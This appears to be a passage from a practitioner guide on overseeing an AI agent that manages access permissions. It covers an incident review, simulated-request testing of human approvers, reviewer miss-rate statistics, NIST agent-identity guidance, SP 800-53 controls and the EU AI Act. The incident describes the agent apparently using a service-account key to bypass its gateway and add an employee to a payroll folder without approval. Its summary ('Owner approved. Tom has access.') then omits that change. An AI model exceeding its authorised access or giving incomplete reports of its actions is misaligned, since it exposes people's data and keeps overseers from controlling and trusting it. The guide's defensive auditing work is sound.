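| 11:01 | Provisioning service and file storage | Tom receives read access to the price list. |
| 11:20 | File storage only | An account called `svc-maint` adds Tom to Finance-Shared. |
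| 11:21 | Agent's summary | "Owner approved. Tom has access." |

The owner is right. Both sentences in the agent's summary are true of the price list, but they leave out the group membership. Version 12 of the policy required approval for the change at 11:20, and the change has no matching approval, so it was unauthorised.

These entries don't yet prove that the agent made the change, because several programs could hold the key to `svc-maint`. The gateway has no entry because the call bypassed it. If the security log from the agent's machine shows that the agent opened a configuration file containing the key at 11:19 and connected to the file storage a minute later, that log and the 11:20 entry together are strong evidence that the agent made the change. If the ticket also shows that Priya wrote at 11:15 that Tom couldn't open a linked spreadsheet, the likely cause is an overeager attempt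 to help.

The company should remove Tom from the group, revoke the key and search for other changes made with it. It also has to find out which pay records Tom opened and whether it must tell the employees concerned. TechRadar recommends replaying the incident before switching the agent back on, to confirm that monitoring now detects the same sequence.

With 90-day retention, the file storage would have deleted the 11:20 entry on 1 June, a week before the complaint. The auditor would have had the owner's signed request and an agent's summary that seemed to agree with it, but nothing to explain how Tom got into the payroll folder. A nightly comparison of the logs would have found the problem on the day it happened.

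How the company classifies the incident affects whether it is counted. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes voluntary incident practices that NIST and two other US agencies published on 16 October 2026, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. Their definition of a control incident covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take. If the agent had added Tom because of hidden instructions in the spreadsheet, the definition would exclude the action because it was instructed. An IAM team should count both cases, because the payroll records are exposed either way.

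### Testing approvers with simulated requests

Log comparison can't reveal a harmful request that an approver accepted in the normal way, because the approval and the change match. To measure how often this happens, the company can test its approvers:

1. **Write the cases.** Prepare 60 requests that an approver should refuse and 60 that an approver should accept. The harmful ones could include ten each of six kinds: a group with a confusingly similar name, excessive access, a missing end date, a requester without authority, harm that depends on earlier steps, and a misleading explanation from the agent. Two people should agree on the right answer to each case before anyone uses it.
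2. **Make them harmless.** Give the provisioning service a list of the test requests' digests and have it refuse to run them. The list can only stop requests, so an error in it may delay someone's work but can't grant access.
3. **Mix them with real work.** Send two harmful and two legitimate simulations a day for 30 working days. Use the names of colleagues who have agreed to take part, so that an approver who calls the requester doesn't expose the test.
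4. **Discuss the results.** Tell approvers beforehand that tests will happen, but not when. Afterwards, show them what they missed and ask what the screen failed to make clear.

Spreading out the cases keeps harmful requests fairly rare. If the team's four approvers handle 40 real requests a day, about one request in 22 will be a simulated harmful one, compared with half in some published experiments. At five minutes per request, reviewing both real and simulated requests takes the team 220 minutes a day, which three approvers could manage if one were away.

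The results might look like this:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate | Harmful simulations approved, divided by those answered | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Wrongful refusal rate | Legitimate simulations refused, divided by those answered | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| Response time | Time from delivery to answer | Median 50 minutes; slowest tenth over 6 hours |
| Executions without approval | Real changes in the target's log with no matching valid approval | 1 in 30 days |

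The company should count lapsed requests separately, because a lapse doesn't show that anybody noticed a problem. Recording how long an approver had the request open is also useful, because a 50-minute response may include only one minute of reading.

With 60 cases, an unsafe approval rate of 40% has a 95% interval of roughly 29% to 53%. That is precise enough to show that the team has a serious problem, but not to rank its members. Each of the four approvers would see only about 15 harmful cases, and one who refused nine of them could have a true catch rate from 36% to 80%. Ranking approvers would also encourage them to refuse anything doubtful, which would improve their scores but turn away people with genuine requests.

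The company should investigate even a single execution without approval, because it means something bypassed the control. It should also repeat the enforcement tests it ran before launch and add test requests whose approval is missing or already used, which the provisioning service should reject.

### Why 59 clean tests are needed

Suppose a reviewer catches every harmful case in a test. A short test might produce that result by luck. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of getting through *n* independent cases without a miss is

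(1 − *m*)ⁿ

A reviewer with a 5% miss rate has a 0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 5.1% chance of missing none of 58 cases, and a 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.9% chance of missing none of 59. So 59 is the smallest number of cases for which a clean result supports a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence.

The team needs 299 cases with no misses to support a miss rate below 1%. If it allows one miss, it needs 93 cases to support a rate below 5%. It has to choose the number of cases and allowed misses in advance, because if it keeps adding cases until the result looks good, it will eventually pass a poor reviewer.

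Even a reviewer with a true miss rate of 2% would pass the 59-case test, which allows no misses, only about 30% of the time. Human approvers with the catch rates found in the published experiments would almost never pass, so it makes more sense to estimate their miss rate than to require a clean result. The 59-case standard is better suited to an automated reviewer.

The cases also have to be independent. Fixed code gives the same answer to the same request every time, so running one request 59 times counts as one test. Changing only the name in Tom's request adds little, since someone who misses the payroll folder once will probably miss it again. The results for each kind of mistake are weaker still because they come from fewer cases. Ten clean cases involving a missing end date suggest only that the miss rate for that mistake is below about 26%.

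Above all, the calculation assumes that future requests resemble the test cases. If all 59 cases involve groups and folders, a perfect score is weak evidence of how the reviewer will handle a request to create credentials for another agent. The team can't sample at random from attacks that nobody has invented yet, and an attacker who learns what the reviewer catches will try something else. A new model, application or approver can also make an old result unreliable. The team should rerun its tests after such changes, add a case for each real incident and keep some cases hidden from whoever tunes the reviewer.

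Even a 5% miss rate may be too high. If four harmful requests reach the reviewer each working day, the reviewer would let one through every five working days on average.

### NIST's 2026 guidance on agent identity

In its post of 27 August 2026, NIST warns that relying too heavily on approval requests leads people to click through them reflexively, as they do with repeated login prompts. Companies often ask for human approval so they can later prove who authorised an action, but NIST says a reflexive click "undermines the non-repudiation and accountability it was meant to provide." The log would contain a valid signature from someone who never considered the request, which is a good reason to test approvers as well as check their signatures.

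NIST acknowledges that there may be no standards for this problem. It mentions an idea from AI model providers, approved "flight plans" for an agent's actions, as one way to reduce the number of prompts and keep sensitive information out of them. NIST describes the idea in one sentence and does not specify what a plan must contain.

A useful flight plan for access management would resemble the manager's earlier approval to add up to thirty listed employees to one group by Friday. An auditor could then check each change against the plan's terms and confirm that the agent didn't exceed the limit.

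Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continued the series on 27 October. Biometric Update summarises the ten tenets, and five points in its summary bear directly on approval. The checks in the right-hand column are suggestions for applying them:

| What the tenets call for | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Every agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it | Whether the target's log names the agent or only a shared account |
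| Access is minimal, temporary and revocable | Whether a revoked token still works |
| People become involved when the stakes rise | Whether a request for an administrator role waits for approval |
| What an agent may do is separate from what it decides to try | Whether the application refuses a forbidden command from the agent |
| A tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter | Whether an edit made with the agent's credentials fails or leaves a trace |

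The tenets are guidance and aren't legally binding. According to Biometric Update, NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and plans a practice guide with example systems built in its laboratory. An organisation should apply the tenets based on the risk posed by what its agent does, where it runs and which data and tools it can use.

NIST's work on agent identity standards is still at an early stage. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* quotes NIST's Ryan Galluzzo as saying that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when his team begins such a project. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI.) Suppliers therefore cannot yet accurately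 advertise full compliance with a NIST standard for agent identity, because none exists.

### Separation of duties and change control under SP 800-53

Established security requirements already cover much of this topic. US federal agencies must apply NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, to most of their information systems. They choose a low, moderate or high baseline according to the harm a failure could cause, then adjust the controls to the system. Private companies generally follow the catalogue by choice or because a contract requires it.

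These controls from Revision 5 matter most for an IAM agent:

| Control | What it requires | Application to an IAM agent | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-2, account management | Approval for new accounts, and regular reviews of existing ones | Somebody approves the agent's account and any account it asks to create | All |
| AC-5, separation of duties | The organisation identifies duties that different people must perform, and sets access accordingly | The requester can't approve the request | Moderate, high |
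| AC-3(2), dual authorisation | Two authorised people approve the actions that the organisation selects | Two approvers for an administrator role | None |
| CM-3, configuration change control | The organisation reviews, approves or rejects, and records the changes it has chosen to control | Review of a new sign-in policy | Moderate, high |
| CM-5, access restrictions for change | The organisation enforces limits on who can change the system | Only the provisioning service can write permissions | All |
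| AU-9, protection of audit information | Protection of logs against unauthorised access, alteration and deletion | The agent can't edit its own record | All |

AC-5 concerns the duties of individuals, so a company that has one agent propose a change and another approve it shouldn't count the second agent as a separate person, though the arrangement may still be a useful check. In its discussion of the control, NIST recommends that people who administer access not administer the audit logs, since they could otherwise hide their own mistakes.

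None of the baselines includes dual authorisation, so an agency that wants two approvers has to add the requirement itself and justify it mainly by its own assessment of the risk.

Under CM-3, the organisation decides which kinds of change to control. A sign-in policy for all staff clearly qualifies, while adding one employee to a group usually falls under account management. At the moderate and high baselines, enhancement CM-3(2) also requires testing before the organisation finalises a change, and report-only results could supply part of the evidence. The closest match to an approval step is enhancement CM-3(1), which applies at the high baseline and requires an automated mechanism that blocks changes until the designated approvals arrive.

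Control AU-3 of SP 800-53 also requires audit records to establish what happened, when and where, the source and outcome of the event, and the people or systems involved. It doesn't explicitly require the policy version or the proposal shown to the approver, so an auditor could have a compliant log and still be unable to judge whether the approver's decision was reasonable.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

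Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of *high-risk* AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

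The EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every action of a high-risk system. Depending on the risk, someone who monitors the system and can intervene may be enough. However, Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm a match from certain remote biometric identification systems before anybody acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's listed areas of use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices.

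Whether an IAM agent is classified as high-risk depends on its purpose. The areas listed in Annex III include employment, education, law enforcement, critical infrastructure and access to essential services, such as welfare benefits and credit. An agent that grants permission to open a folder doesn't fall under that last area. The list also excludes biometric systems whose sole purpose is to verify that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that confirms an approver's identity.

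The same agent could become high-risk if the company gave it another purpose. Suppose managers begin using it to analyse sign-in logs and rate how reliably employees work. Annex III covers AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, so this use would probably make the agent high-risk even if its permissions stayed the same. An agent that controls access at a power company needs closer review, because the Act covers safety components of critical infrastructure but its recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. The company should record the agent's intended purpose and review the classification whenever that purpose changes.
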